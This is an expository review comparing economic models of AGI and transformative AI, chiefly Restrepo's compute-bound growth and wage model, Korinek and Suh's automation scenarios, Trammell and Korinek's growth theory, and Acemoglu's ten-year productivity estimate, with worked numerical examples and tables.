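# Pascual Restrepo's AGI Labor Model Compared with Other Economics of Transformative AI

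## Restrepo's model of an economy that runs on compute

Transformative AI is AI capable enough to change how a whole economy works. Economists disagree widely about what would happen to growth and wages if machines did most or all of the work that people do now. Pascual Restrepo of Yale University concludes that growth would follow the supply of computing power. Wages would settle at the cost of the computing that could replace a worker, and labor's share of income would fall toward zero. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh trace several possible paths for wages, and Philip Trammell and Korinek review what growth theory implies for such an economy. Daron Acemoglu, looking only ten years ahead, expects a small gain in productivity.

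All four works use or review a task model, in which output comes from many tasks, each done by people or machines depending on who has the comparative advantage. Restrepo built much of this framework with Acemoglu. *Tasks At Work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) uses it to separate four kinds of technological change: making workers better at the tasks they already do, making machines better at theirs, moving a task from workers to machines, and creating new tasks. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) describes how automation displaces workers from tasks and always lowers the labor share, the fraction of total income that goes to wages, while new tasks in which people have the advantage raise it again.

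Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) applies the framework to the limiting case in which machines can do every valuable task. New tasks then don't protect workers for long, because machines can do those too. The National Bureau of Economic Research lists the paper as chapter 9 of its volume *The Economics of Transformative AI* and still marks it as a preliminary draft. Restrepo seems to have published nothing further on the subject in 2026. His profile at the Stone Center on Inequality and Shaping the Future of Work lists no newer paper on AGI, and *Tasks at work* (2026), the final version of his review with Acemoglu and Kong, is about task models in general.

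Restrepo discloses that he has been a member of the Economic Advisory Council of the AI company Anthropic since May 2025. Hendrick (2025) reported in *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council* that Korinek is also a member. Anyone can check Restrepo's propositions line by line, so any influence from the affiliation would mostly affect his choice of premises.

### Two premises and one equation

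The first premise is that the economy develops AGI, which Restrepo defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute, whether or not doing so is profitable. Compute is the number of computations the economy's chips and data centers can perform per unit of time. Restrepo uses α for the compute needed to match one unit of human work in a given task. A task's α is infinite while nobody knows how to automate it, and algorithmic progress brings it down to a finite final value.

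The second premise is that compute, though finite at any moment, grows without bound. As evidence, Restrepo cites the rise in world computing capacity from about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 1980 to 10¹⁸ in 2007. He puts capacity at 10²¹ now, with an estimated long-run ceiling near 10⁵⁴.

The first premise is bold because it covers physical and social work. For physical work, Restrepo uses "compute" to mean a bundle of computing and energy that also runs machines. For social work, he argues that enough compute can make up for the lack of a human. A therapist's α may be enormous, because a machine substitute would have to know the patient perfectly and be available at all hours, but it is still finite. Sport and art are harder to reconcile with the premise because people value them partly for the human performer. In his conference slides, *We Wont Be Missed*, Restrepo replies that such work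 competes with AI-made entertainment and is unlikely to hold back growth. He adds that even if everyone came to value some art form without limit, it would support rising wages only for a select few.

One equation then does most of the work:

work done in a task = human labor in it + (compute in it ÷ α)

The plus sign means that people and compute are perfect substitutes within a task, at a rate that differs from task to task. Restrepo assumes very little about how tasks combine into output, mainly that each task has diminishing returns and that returns to scale are constant, meaning that doubling all inputs doubles output. Workers have skills, and each skill covers its own set of tasks.

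### Why the economy automates every bottleneck

Restrepo divides work into two kinds, according to what happens as output grows without limit. Bottleneck work must either expand too or become infinitely valuable. His examples include producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay fixed without becoming infinitely valuable. He suggests crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics as examples. (The July 2025 draft, *We Wont be Missed*, uses "accessory" instead of "supplementary".) He offers these lists only as illustrations, since the boundary depends on what people will want in the future.

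The word "bottleneck" has caused some confusion. In a podcast episode about the paper, *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, economist Andrey Fradkin tells his fellow economist Seth Benzell that conference participants wanted a different term, because most of them took a bottleneck to be a small step that still needs a human. Benzell ties the distinction between bottleneck and supplementary work to the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input replaces another, and counts tasks that replace each other fairly easily as supplementary. Restrepo's definition is stricter, and a task is supplementary only if its value levels off when its supply is fixed and output grows. With any constant, finite elasticity, that value rises without limit, though perhaps slowly, so every task is a bottleneck. In *Discussion*, their comment on the chapter, Thompson,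 Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) give an example in which the value levels off for all tasks.

Restrepo's first result is that the economy eventually automates every bottleneck. Compute can do all tasks, so the economy could always spread it evenly across them. Output would then grow at least in proportion to compute, so it has no ceiling. Suppose that only people do some bottleneck task. The supply of people is fixed, so the quantity of this work cannot grow without limit. By the definition of a bottleneck, its marginal product must then grow without limit. (The marginal product is the extra output from one more unit of an input, which is also the input's pay in a competitive market.) The value of compute in its other uses does not rise once algorithms have settled, because returns diminish. At some point, therefore, moving compute into the human task must raise output.

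This is consistent with Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, by which two countries gain from trade by specializing. Restrepo notes that Ricardo's own example requires only one of the two countries to specialize. A large enough country makes both goods and fixes their relative price, and in this model AI is the large country. If AI only baked bread and people only made wine, the supply of bread would grow with compute while the supply of wine stayed fixed, because the workforce doesn't grow. An economy that needs both would do better to put some compute into wine.

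### The wage as the value of compute saved

Take the case in which all work is a bottleneck, so that compute ends up in every task. A worker who does one unit of a task frees α units of compute for use elsewhere. Labor can therefore go into the same pool as compute, with each worker converted at the α of the task he or she does. Constant returns to scale make output proportional to the size of the pool:

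output = A × (compute + compute-equivalent of all workers)

Here A is the output that one more unit of compute yields. Workers add most to the pool by doing the task with the highest α among those their skill covers. That α is the skill's compute-equivalent, and the wage is A times the compute-equivalent. In the limit, labor and compute contribute to output additively, even if they may have multiplied each other before AGI.

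For example, suppose output is the square root of the product of the amounts of task 1 and task 2. A unit of task 1 takes 1 unit of compute, a unit of task 2 takes 4, and each of 100 workers can do one unit of either. Without compute, 50 workers do each task, output is 50 and the wage is 0.5. With AGI and plentiful compute, all the workers move to task 2, where each saves 4 units of compute, so together they are equivalent to 400 units. Output is highest when the total of compute and these 400 units, P, is split equally between the tasks. That gives P/2 units of task 1 and P/8 of task 2, so output is P/4. A is therefore 0.25, output is 0.25 × (compute + 400), and the wage is 0.25 × 4 = 1. This formula holds once compute reaches 400. Below that, compute is used only for task 1.

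| Compute | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 400 | 200 | 1 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 350 | 1 | about 29% |
| 10,000 | 2,600 | 1 | about 4% |

The wage doubles and then stops rising, while output keeps growing at close to the rate of compute. The labor share falls toward zero because total wages are fixed. The example also explains the chapter's title. If half the workers quit, output falls by half in the economy without compute, but only from 2,600 to 2,550 when compute stands at 10,000.

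For a sense of scale, Restrepo uses the human brain, at very roughly 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second, as a stand-in for a worker's compute-equivalent. Several billion people then come to at most about 10²⁸, which is next to nothing beside 10⁵⁴. The same arithmetic also shows how far off that limit is. Even on the low figure for the brain, humanity outweighs the 10²¹ that he gives for today's machines at least a thousandfold. And the brain is only a rough guide, since what matters is how much compute the best algorithm needs to do the job. (Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, gives 10¹⁸ as the figure for all human brains combined; it belongs to a single brain.)

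In this limit, nearly all income goes to the owners of compute. Restrepo mentions two possible responses: a universal income and treating compute as a public resource like land.

### Work that machines leave alone

Supplementary work changes the picture less than one might hope. Suppose an economy makes energy and live music. One unit of compute yields one unit of energy, which adds 1 to output. A concert adds 2, as long as there is at least as much energy as music. Replacing the musician would take 5 units of compute. Energy is a bottleneck because output cannot exceed three times its quantity. Music is supplementary because a concert is worth 2 however large the economy gets.

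Five units of compute add 5 to output in energy but only 2 in music. More compute doesn't change that comparison, so nobody ever automates the concerts, and a musician who gives one concert per period always earns 2. That wage is capped at 5, because if audiences valued a concert at more than 5, compute would move into music, and the musician could not earn more than the cost of the compute that does the same job.

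Restrepo explains that this work survives because the economy already has so many workers for it that their wages are too low to justify spending compute on it. He raises the "intriguing possibility" that much of today's work is of this kind and may never be automated. Lichtenberg's article changes "much" to "most" and presents the possibility as a forecast. The model doesn't determine how large the supplementary part of the economy is.

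### The no-AGI zone

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they would in an economy with no compute. Suppose a small representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced the way people did before. Under constant returns to scale, a small copy of the old economy is just as productive per head, so the group would produce output equal to its old wages. The rest of the economy would lose the group's contribution, which equals its current wages. A competitive economy already maximizes output, so the move can't raise total output, and current wages must be at least as high as the old ones. In the two-task example, ten workers who moved to the zone would produce 5 there, and the economy they left would lose 10.

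The proof assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If production also takes land or minerals, people in the zone have to compete with the AI economy for them, and the argument fails. Restrepo thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of such inputs. He adds that the total of wages and returns to land and other scarce inputs would still rise. The guarantee applies to total wages, so individual workers could still lose. It also compares wages with those in an economy without any compute, and Thompson and colleagues doubt that workers who start from today's partly automated economy would gain.

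### Smooth and jagged transitions

The path to this limit depends on whether the algorithms or the compute to run them arrives later. Restrepo works out the two extremes for an economy in which all work is a bottleneck and more compute in one area raises the value of labor in others.

When compute is scarce, the economy knows how to automate a task before it can afford to. It starts with the tasks that need the least compute. As compute takes over one of them, the workers who do it drift to their remaining tasks, and their wage declines gradually along with the price of compute. Once they have all left, their wage climbs again, because growing compute elsewhere makes their remaining work more valuable. Finally compute reaches their most demanding task, and from then on the wage equals their compute-equivalent times the price of compute. Total wages rise throughout. The table above traces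 a simple version, in which the wage holds at 0.5 while compute takes over task 1, then rises to 1 and stays there. (With only two tasks the price of compute happens to be constant at first, so the temporary dip is missing.)

When compute is plentiful and algorithms are the constraint, wages can instead fall suddenly. Suppose the same economy already has 10,000 units of compute but nobody knows how to automate task 2. All 100 workers do task 2, output is 1,000, and the wage is 5. Once the algorithm is found, output jumps to 2,600 and the wage immediately drops to 1. The lost 4 was a scarcity premium, the part of a wage that exists because machines cannot yet do the work. Restrepo shows that automating a skill's last task always causes such a fall, while earlier automations can push the wage either way. Even after the fall, the workers earn twice what they would without compute.

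Lichtenberg thinks the present looks more like this jagged case. He compares the premium with pay on US data-center sites, where construction workers earn about 32 percent more than on other projects. The comparison is weak evidence, since a building boom raises builders' pay whether or not a machine could one day do the job. Restrepo thinks the real path could mix the two cases. In his slides, he suggests that a few very valuable uses of AI, such as science, might use so much compute that most other jobs change slowly.

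### When compute also does science

So far technology has stood still once the algorithms are in place. Restrepo's extension multiplies output by a stock of knowledge, which scientific work expands. Ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows, and the parameter β measures how fast: the growth rate of knowledge equals scientific work divided by knowledge raised to the power β. In older models of this type, population limits scientific work. Here AGI automates the scientific bottlenecks too, so scientific work eventually grows at the rate of compute. For knowledge to grow steadily, its β-th power has to keep pace, which means that knowledge grows at the growth rate of compute divided by β. Output gains from the extra compute and the extra knowledge together:

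growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

If β is 1 and compute grows by 10 percent a year, output grows by about 20 percent a year. This is very fast but steady exponential growth, even if the population shrinks, and Restrepo stresses that output does not explode unless compute does. This result depends heavily on his assumption that the growth of compute is determined outside the model.

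Restrepo also calculates the share of compute a planner should give to science. The share is larger when ideas are easier to find and when people are more patient. With the same numbers, a discount rate of 2 percent and logarithmic utility, his formula gives about 45 percent. An economy that starts with less knowledge than its research resources could support should at first give science more than its long-run share.

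In the extension, wages grow instead of staying constant, though Restrepo gives this little attention in his closing discussion. Knowledge multiplies all of output, including what a worker contributes, so the wage becomes knowledge × A × the compute-equivalent of the skill. Wages therefore grow at the same rate as knowledge, which is the growth rate of compute divided by β. With β at 1 and compute growing by 10 percent a year, wages rise by about 10 percent a year, half as fast as output, and the labor share still goes to zero.

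## Korinek, Suh and Trammell: wages and growth when machines can be accumulated

Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given, whereas Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the investment that produces the machines. Households consume part of what the economy produces and invest the rest in capital, a single stock that covers computers, robots, power plants and factories. Capital takes time to build up, so automation can outpace the supply of machines, and wages can fall when this happens.

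The model ranks tasks by how much computation each one needs. An automation frontier moves up the ranking at a steady exponential rate, much as chip performance has grown under Moore's law. Capital can replace labor one for one in tasks below the frontier, while only people can do the tasks above it. The economy reaches AGI when the frontier passes the hardest task that people can do. All workers are alike. Tasks are gross complements, so doing more of one task makes up poorly for a shortage of another.

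### When labor is scarce

Suppose capital does every task below the frontier and people do the rest. If there is more capital per automated task than labor per human task, labor is the scarce input and earns a scarcity premium over capital. As the frontier rises, the same capital has to cover more tasks while workers crowd into fewer, until the two amounts are equal. Beyond that point some workers do automated tasks alongside the machines, and a unit of labor earns exactly what a unit of capital earns. Output is then

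output = A × (capital + labor)

and a unit of either input earns A. Here A is total factor productivity, or output per unit of all inputs combined, which the model takes as given. The premium disappears once the automated share of tasks reaches capital ÷ (capital + labor), whatever the elasticity of substitution.

In an economy with 10 units of capital, 1 unit of labor, an A of 1 and an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks, output is 1 ÷ (s²/10 + (1 − s)²), where s is the automated share of tasks. The wage is (output × (1 − s))².

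| Automated share of tasks | Capital per automated task | Labor per human task | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 20 | 2 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 14.3 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 90% | 11.1 | 10 | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 10/11 | 11 | 11 | 11 | 1 | 9% |

Without automation the capital is useless. Early automation makes it useful and lets people concentrate on the tasks only they can do, and most of the gain goes to wages. The wage peaks when machines can do about 70 percent of tasks. Between 70 and 90 percent, output still rises by half, but the wage falls by three quarters because workers are left with a small set of tasks where extra labor adds little. Past 10/11 (about 91 percent), further automation changes neither output nor the wage.

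The wage falls later and more steeply when tasks complement each other more strongly. With an elasticity of 0.2 and the same amounts of capital and labor, Korinek and Suh find that the wage rises until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks, then drops by about 85 percent before that share reaches 91 percent.

More capital can reverse the fall in wages. At 90 percent automation, increasing capital from 10 units to 100 would raise the wage from 1.2 to about 30, because labor would be scarce again in the tasks left to people.

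### The race between automation and saving

Whether wages keep rising therefore depends on whether saving keeps up with automation. When machines can do 90 percent of tasks, labor stays scarce only if there are more than 9 units of capital for each unit of labor. At 99 percent it takes more than 99 units, and at 99.9 percent more than 999.

If there is a hardest task, the share of tasks left to people reaches zero at a finite date. Saving cannot preserve the wage premium until then, because no finite amount of capital would be enough, so the wage falls to A shortly before full automation. One reason to expect a hardest task is that human brains have limited computing capacity.

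The outcome can be different if the ranking has a long tail of ever harder tasks. Korinek and Suh model this case so that machines take over a constant percentage of the remaining human tasks each year. The tasks never run out, and labor stays scarce as long as capital can grow faster than the remaining human share shrinks. As automation nears completion, the long-run growth rate of capital approaches

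(A − discount rate − depreciation rate) ÷ η

where the discount rate measures how impatient households are and η measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption over time. With the values that Korinek and Suh use, this is (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) ÷ 2, or 18 percent a year.

Suppose machines take over x percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and the elasticity is again 0.5. If x is below 9, the pace of automation limits growth. Wages and output both grow at 2x percent a year, and labor keeps a constant share of income. If x is between 9 and 18, the supply of capital is the limit. Wages still grow forever, at 2 × (18 − x) percent, but more slowly than output. If x is above 18, automation outruns saving and the wage falls to A for good. Faster automation thus helps wages up to a point and then hurts them. (For x between 9 and 18, the paper's proposition has the labor share going to one.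 Its own growth rates imply that the share goes to zero, because output grows at 18 percent and wages grow more slowly.)

The losses need not hit everyone at once. In an extension, workers differ in the hardest task they can do. Workers whose hardest task the frontier has passed earn A, and the others keep their premium. If skills also have a long tail, a shrinking group at the top could earn ever more while almost everyone else earns as much as a unit of capital.

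### Four simulated scenarios

Korinek and Suh simulate four paths for the frontier. At the start, machines do about 61 percent of tasks and there are 4.6 units of capital per unit of labor, so wages make up 66 percent of income. The dates for AGI follow predictions by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. The simulations illustrate the theory and are not forecasts.

| Scenario | Path of automation | Result |
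|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1 percent of the remaining human tasks each year | Output grows by about 2 percent a year, and total wages rise almost in step |
| AGI in 20 years | Machines can do every task after 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before full automation; long-run growth is 18 percent a year |
| AGI in 5 years | Machines can do every task after 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years, and growth takes off sooner |
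| Burst of automation | Machines take over many tasks within a few years, but a long tail remains | Wages collapse early and recover from about year 9 |

In the last scenario, the tail of tasks left to humans might survive for legal or cultural reasons. The burst of automation leaves too little capital for the tasks that machines can now do, so the wage premium for scarce labor disappears. But households keep saving, and by about year 9 there is enough capital to make labor scarce again.

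The 18 percent depends heavily on the assumed value of A. An A of 0.5 means that a unit of capital produces half its own value in output every year once machines can do everything. With an A of 0.3, the same formula gives 8 percent.

The size of the wage collapse is even less certain. With these parameters, the wage falls from about 1.4 to 0.5, a loss of nearly two thirds. It ends so low because one unit of capital is assumed to replace one unit of labor, and a unit of capital costs only about half of what a worker initially produces in a year. If replacing a worker took more capital, the final wage would be higher.

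In a February 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trammell calls the calculation of this wage level misguided and reports that Korinek agreed there was no particular justification for the way it was done. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, explain that data from today's economy cannot separate labor's productivity from its weight in the production function. At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling both leaves output unchanged, so both versions fit the data equally well. Under perfect substitution, the same doubling quadruples the wage. This criticism undermines the level at which wages end up, but not their initial rise.

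*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a later working paper from the Anthropic Institute, covers only the period to 2030 and leaves out rapid advances in robotics. It attaches no probabilities to its scenarios. In the most extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, GDP is 32 percent higher than it would be without AI, and the labor share falls from 60 to 45 percent. Wages are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI in cognitive occupations and 34 percent higher in all others. Even in this scenario, workers whose tasks AI cannot do gain from automation, much as they do on the rising part of Korinek and Suh's wage curve.

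### Machines that build machines

Trammell and Korinek revised their review of the growth literature in September 2025, and the *Annual Review of Economics* published it in 2026. They ask when AI would end the industrial era's roughly constant growth in output per person and roughly constant labor share. Today the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is at most one, so adding machines without people to operate them soon achieves little. Lasting growth therefore requires technology that makes workers more productive. In rich countries such technology has improved by about 2 percent a year.

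Machines that can replace workers remove this limit. The simplest case is perfect substitution:

output = A × capital + B × labor

In this equation, A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, and B is what a worker produces alone. Suppose A is 0.4 and households invest half of output. Ignoring wear and tear and the small contribution of labor, the stock of machines grows by 20 percent a year without any new technology. If A rises to 0.6, growth rises to 30 percent, so the growth rate keeps rising as long as A keeps improving. Trammell and Korinek expect inventors to concentrate on A, because better machines are more profitable once labor no longer limits output.

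Rapid growth with a plummeting labor share can also happen without a sudden advance in AI. If it is possible to build machines for every job at some fixed cost, rising wages will eventually make those machines worth buying. Trammell and Korinek conclude that this outcome will probably come at some point, whether or not current data suggest that it is near.

Fast growth and a stable labor share can occur together in one special case, where machines reproduce themselves without human help and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in producing consumer goods is exactly one. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because the result fails if the elasticity differs even slightly from one.

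### Rising wages with a vanishing labor share

Wages can rise or fall as the labor share falls, because total wages equal the labor share times output, and output is growing fast. The direction depends on whether machines are perfect substitutes for people or only gross substitutes, with a finite elasticity of substitution above one.

Under perfect substitution, a worker adds B to output however many machines there are. Wages therefore stagnate unless B rises, much as the wage in Restrepo's model stays at the value of the compute that a worker replaces. For imperfect substitution, Trammell's forum post gives an example in which output is (√capital + √labor)², without the technology terms. Machines can then produce everything without people, but labor still complements them a little. The table compares the two cases for one unit of labor, with A and B equal to 1.

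| Capital | Wage, perfect substitution | Labor share | Wage, imperfect substitution | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 11 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01% | 101 | 1% |

Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots to immigration. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as the natives, wages return to their old level once the capital stock has caught up with the larger population. If their skills differ, both groups gain from trade. The natives' total wages rise, though natives whose skills most resemble the newcomers' may lose.

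This argument assumes constant returns to scale and a single kind of capital. Like Restrepo's guarantee for total wages, it can fail if production needs a fixed factor such as land. Wages can also fall under constant returns if there are two kinds of capital, robots that work without people and tools that people use. As robots become more productive, investors move capital from tools to robots, leaving workers with less equipment. If one third of the income from production with tools goes to capital, a fourfold increase in robot productivity halves the wage. To keep wages from falling in this case, the technology that helps workers has to improve at least half as fast as the robots. Wages after full automation therefore depend on what kind of machines inventors improve, which growth theory cannot predict.

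### Automating research

Machines could also take over the search for new technology while production still needs people. In the standard model that Trammell and Korinek use,

growth rate of technology ∝ (research effort)^λ ÷ (level of technology)^β

As in Restrepo's extension, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The new parameter λ measures the gain from adding researchers, and it is below one if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. When people do the research, a constant population cannot sustain growth. When machines do it, research effort grows with the capital stock, which grows with output and therefore with technology. This feedback loop sustains growth only if λ is at least as large as β.

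Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that puts λ/β at about 1/3. If λ is 1 and β is 3, doubling technology also doubles research effort, but keeping up the pace would take eight times the effort, so the growth rate of technology falls to a quarter of its previous level. Automating research still raises long-run growth in technology if the population is growing. With population growth of 1 percent a year, it rises from about 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year, which is far from an explosion.

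A temporary surge is still possible. If AI software matched the brain's abilities and efficiency, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human ones. That computing capacity has been doubling about every ten months. The surge might lead to the machines that automate production.

The figure of 1/3 is also uncertain and may not apply to AI. Part of the apparent decline in research productivity may come from hiring less able researchers as the field expands, and copies of the best AI model would avoid that. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu correct for this and get about 3/5. Estimates are about 5 for semiconductors and above 1 for AI software, though neither fully accounts for ideas and inputs from other fields. Other evidence could point the other way. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and some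 knowledge comes only from using a technology in the real economy. Innovators also need time to profit from an invention before a better one replaces it, so they may not invest enough to keep growth accelerating.

Automating production as well makes an explosion much more likely. Better technology raises output, part of the extra output becomes capital, and that capital raises output again. This multiplies the strength of the loop by 1/(1 − α), where α is capital's share of income from production, not the compute requirement in Restrepo's model. At today's α of about one third, the multiplier is 1.5, which raises a λ/β of 1/3 to 1/2, still below the threshold of 1. With that λ/β, the loop crosses the threshold once α exceeds two thirds. If machines can do all production, α is effectively 1, and the loop is strong enough for any positive λ. In the equations, output then becomes infinite in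 finite time. If there is a hard limit on how much extra effort can speed up research, technology improves at a constant rate instead, but the growth rate of output keeps rising.

Korinek and Suh find a similar threshold in an extension of their model. In this extension, A improves through research, and since the wage never falls below A, the wages of production workers explode along with output. Automation can therefore make wages collapse at first and later raise them without limit.

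Two newer papers on this feedback, both co-authored by Korinek, give very different results for the next few years. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research in several sectors whose discoveries help one another. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors lead to infinite growth within six years. In the other paper, Korinek and colleagues find that faster research raises labor productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030, even in their extreme scenario, because research still needs physical work that AI does not speed up. They consider this figure probably a lower bound because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

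## Acemoglu's estimate of a small productivity gain over ten years

Restrepo, Korinek, Suh and Trammell study where growth and wages end up once machines can do most or all work. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates that the AI foreseeable at the time would raise US total factor productivity by at most 0.66 percent in total over about ten years. His calculation does not include AGI, so a small gain by the mid-2030s is compatible with Restrepo's long-run results.

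### Hulten's theorem

The calculation relies on a 1978 result by the economist Charles Hulten:

gain in TFP ≈ share of the economy's costs that AI affects × average cost saving there

Suppose bookkeeping accounts for 5 percent of all costs and new software makes it 20 percent cheaper. That frees 1 percent of the economy's resources, which can produce about 1 percent more output. Firms may also reorganize production around the cheaper task, but in an efficient economy this adds little if the change is small. The total gain is the same whether the software replaces bookkeepers or speeds them up, but who receives it depends on which happens.

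The theorem is less exact for large changes because the shares of spending shift. If tasks are gross complements, a task that becomes much cheaper takes up a smaller share of spending, so further savings on it add less to productivity.

### How the estimate reaches 0.66 percent

Acemoglu starts with ratings of how much of each task AI could do, which Eloundou and colleagues produced with help from the language model GPT-4. Weighting occupations by their total wages, he finds that about 20 percent of US labor tasks are exposed to AI. He then assumes that AI is worth using for 23 percent of these, Svanberg and colleagues' estimate for computer vision. This leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks.

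For the saving on each task, he averages the results of two studies of generative AI, one of writing tasks and one of customer service. The average is 27 percent of labor costs. Labor accounts for only a little over half the cost of the affected work, so the overall saving is 14.4 percent. The result is

20% × 23% × 14.4% ≈ 0.66%

or about 0.06 percentage points a year. Including a study that found larger gains for programmers, or allowing for cheaper chips, raises the ten-year total to about 0.9 percent.

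The April 2024 draft estimated a gain of 0.71 percent over ten years, which is why some later works quote 0.07 percentage points a year. People easily mistake the ten-year total for an annual figure. Marginal Revolution's blog post on the draft, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), corrects this mistake and adds that 0.71 percentage points, apparently per year, would have been a plausible estimate.

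Acemoglu thinks that even 0.66 percent may be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Other tasks depend heavily on context and have no objective measure of success, so AI has to learn them by imitating people. In Fortune (2024), he gave the example of physicians, who could use AI for diagnosis and treatment decisions only if it became much more reliable. He assumes that at most 73 percent of exposed tasks are easy and that AI saves a quarter as much on the hard ones:

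0.66% × (0.73 + 0.27 × 0.25) ≈ 0.53%

Acemoglu calls these assumptions speculative. He kept both totals in the 2025 *Economic Policy* version and does not appear to have published a revised estimate since.

GDP rises by more than TFP because higher productivity makes it worthwhile to add capital. If the capital stock grows in proportion to TFP, GDP rises by 0.93 to 1.16 percent over the decade. If investment responds as it did to earlier automation, the upper bound on the increase is about 1.4 to 1.56 percent. The extra investment comes out of consumption, so people's welfare rises by less than GDP.

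Acemoglu expects AI to widen the gap between capital and labor income, but he does not expect large wage losses for any group. AI affects demographic groups more evenly than earlier automation did. Women with little education are the main exception, and he estimates that their real earnings would probably fall.

### What the estimate leaves out

Acemoglu excludes AI's effects on science from his estimate. He mentions advances in protein folding and crystal structure discovery, but considers large-scale effects of this kind unlikely within ten years. He also leaves out improvements in tasks that machines already do, because generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and earlier software automated.

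New tasks could raise productivity more, but the estimate does not include them either. Some new tasks could be harmful, such as making deepfakes, addictive social media or malicious software. In a very speculative calculation based on research about social media, Acemoglu shows how AI could appear to raise GDP by 2 percent while reducing welfare by 0.72 percent.

Acemoglu mentions AGI only in the introduction, where he says some experts believe it could be near. In a footnote, he writes that Korinek and Suh "predict" baseline GDP growth of 100 percent over ten years and consider an aggressive case of 300 percent. Those numbers come from illustrative simulations in which AGI arrives, so they don't contradict his estimate, which assumes that AGI does not arrive.

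### The same formula with other inputs

The formula multiplies its inputs, so the result changes in proportion to each one. If AI were worth using for every exposed task, the gain would be 20% × 14.4%, or about 2.9% over the decade.

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, object to the 23 percent for two reasons. It treats the cost of AI as constant for ten years, and generative AI may differ from computer vision. They assume that computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, which raises the share of exposed tasks worth giving to AI to about 50 percent. They also put exposure at 60 percent and the labor cost saving at 40 percent:

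60% × 50% × 40% × 57% ≈ 6.8%

Here 57 percent is the labor share in the affected work. The gain is about 0.68 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's. Tripling exposure accounts for the largest part of the difference, but it is also the least well supported change. The 60 percent exposure figure comes from a study that rates abilities instead of tasks and doesn't measure shares of GDP. With the lowest and highest inputs that Aghion and Bunel consider plausible, the formula gives gains from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year.

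Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, estimates a productivity gain of about 20 percent over ten years. Merali had more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers do professional tasks, either alone or with one of 13 language models. Access to a model raised base earnings per minute by 81 percent, and each year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8 percent. Merali extends this trend by five years, to the middle of the decade, when a worker with AI would be 2.75 times as productive as one without. Merali then drops Acemoglu's 23 percent factor and multiplies exposure and the labor share by this 175 percent productivity gain.

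But the formula calls for a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100 percent. A worker who is 2.75 times as productive needs 36 percent of the time, so the saving is 64 percent and the ten-year gain is about 7 percent. (For large changes economists often use logarithms instead, which would give about 11 percent.)

| Estimate | Tasks exposed | Share of these that AI does or assists | Labor cost saving | Labor share | TFP gain over ten years |
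|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53% | 0.66% |
| The same, if every exposed task paid | 20% | 100% | 27% | 53% | 2.9% |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% |
| Merali, with the gain as a cost saving | 20% | 100% | 64% | 57% | 7.2% |

Merali's experiment also suggests that studies of assisted workers may understate what AI could do alone. On analytical tasks, the best models scored above 6 out of 7 without human help, while people using AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had. Participants often made the best models' work worse. A firm that let AI do such tasks alone would gain more than the experiment measures, provided it could trust the results.

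The blog post *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's annual figure with Anthropic's estimate of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, which is based on data about how people use its model Claude. Different assumptions about the gain per task probably explain much of the gap. Korinek and colleagues note that gains in field trials and at leading firms are about a quarter of those estimated from Claude conversations.

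### Links between sectors

In the OECD study *Miracle or Myth?*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024) use a model of many sectors in which a cost saving in one industry makes inputs cheaper for others and AI spreads at different speeds. They estimate that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to US TFP growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to growth in output per worker.

Their model also includes the Baumol effect, which slows growth. If AI mainly improves finance, information technology and professional services, people eventually have enough of these services and spend more of their income on things that are still hard to produce. Average productivity growth then depends increasingly on sectors with little progress. Advances in robotics would weaken this effect by spreading the gains to manual work.

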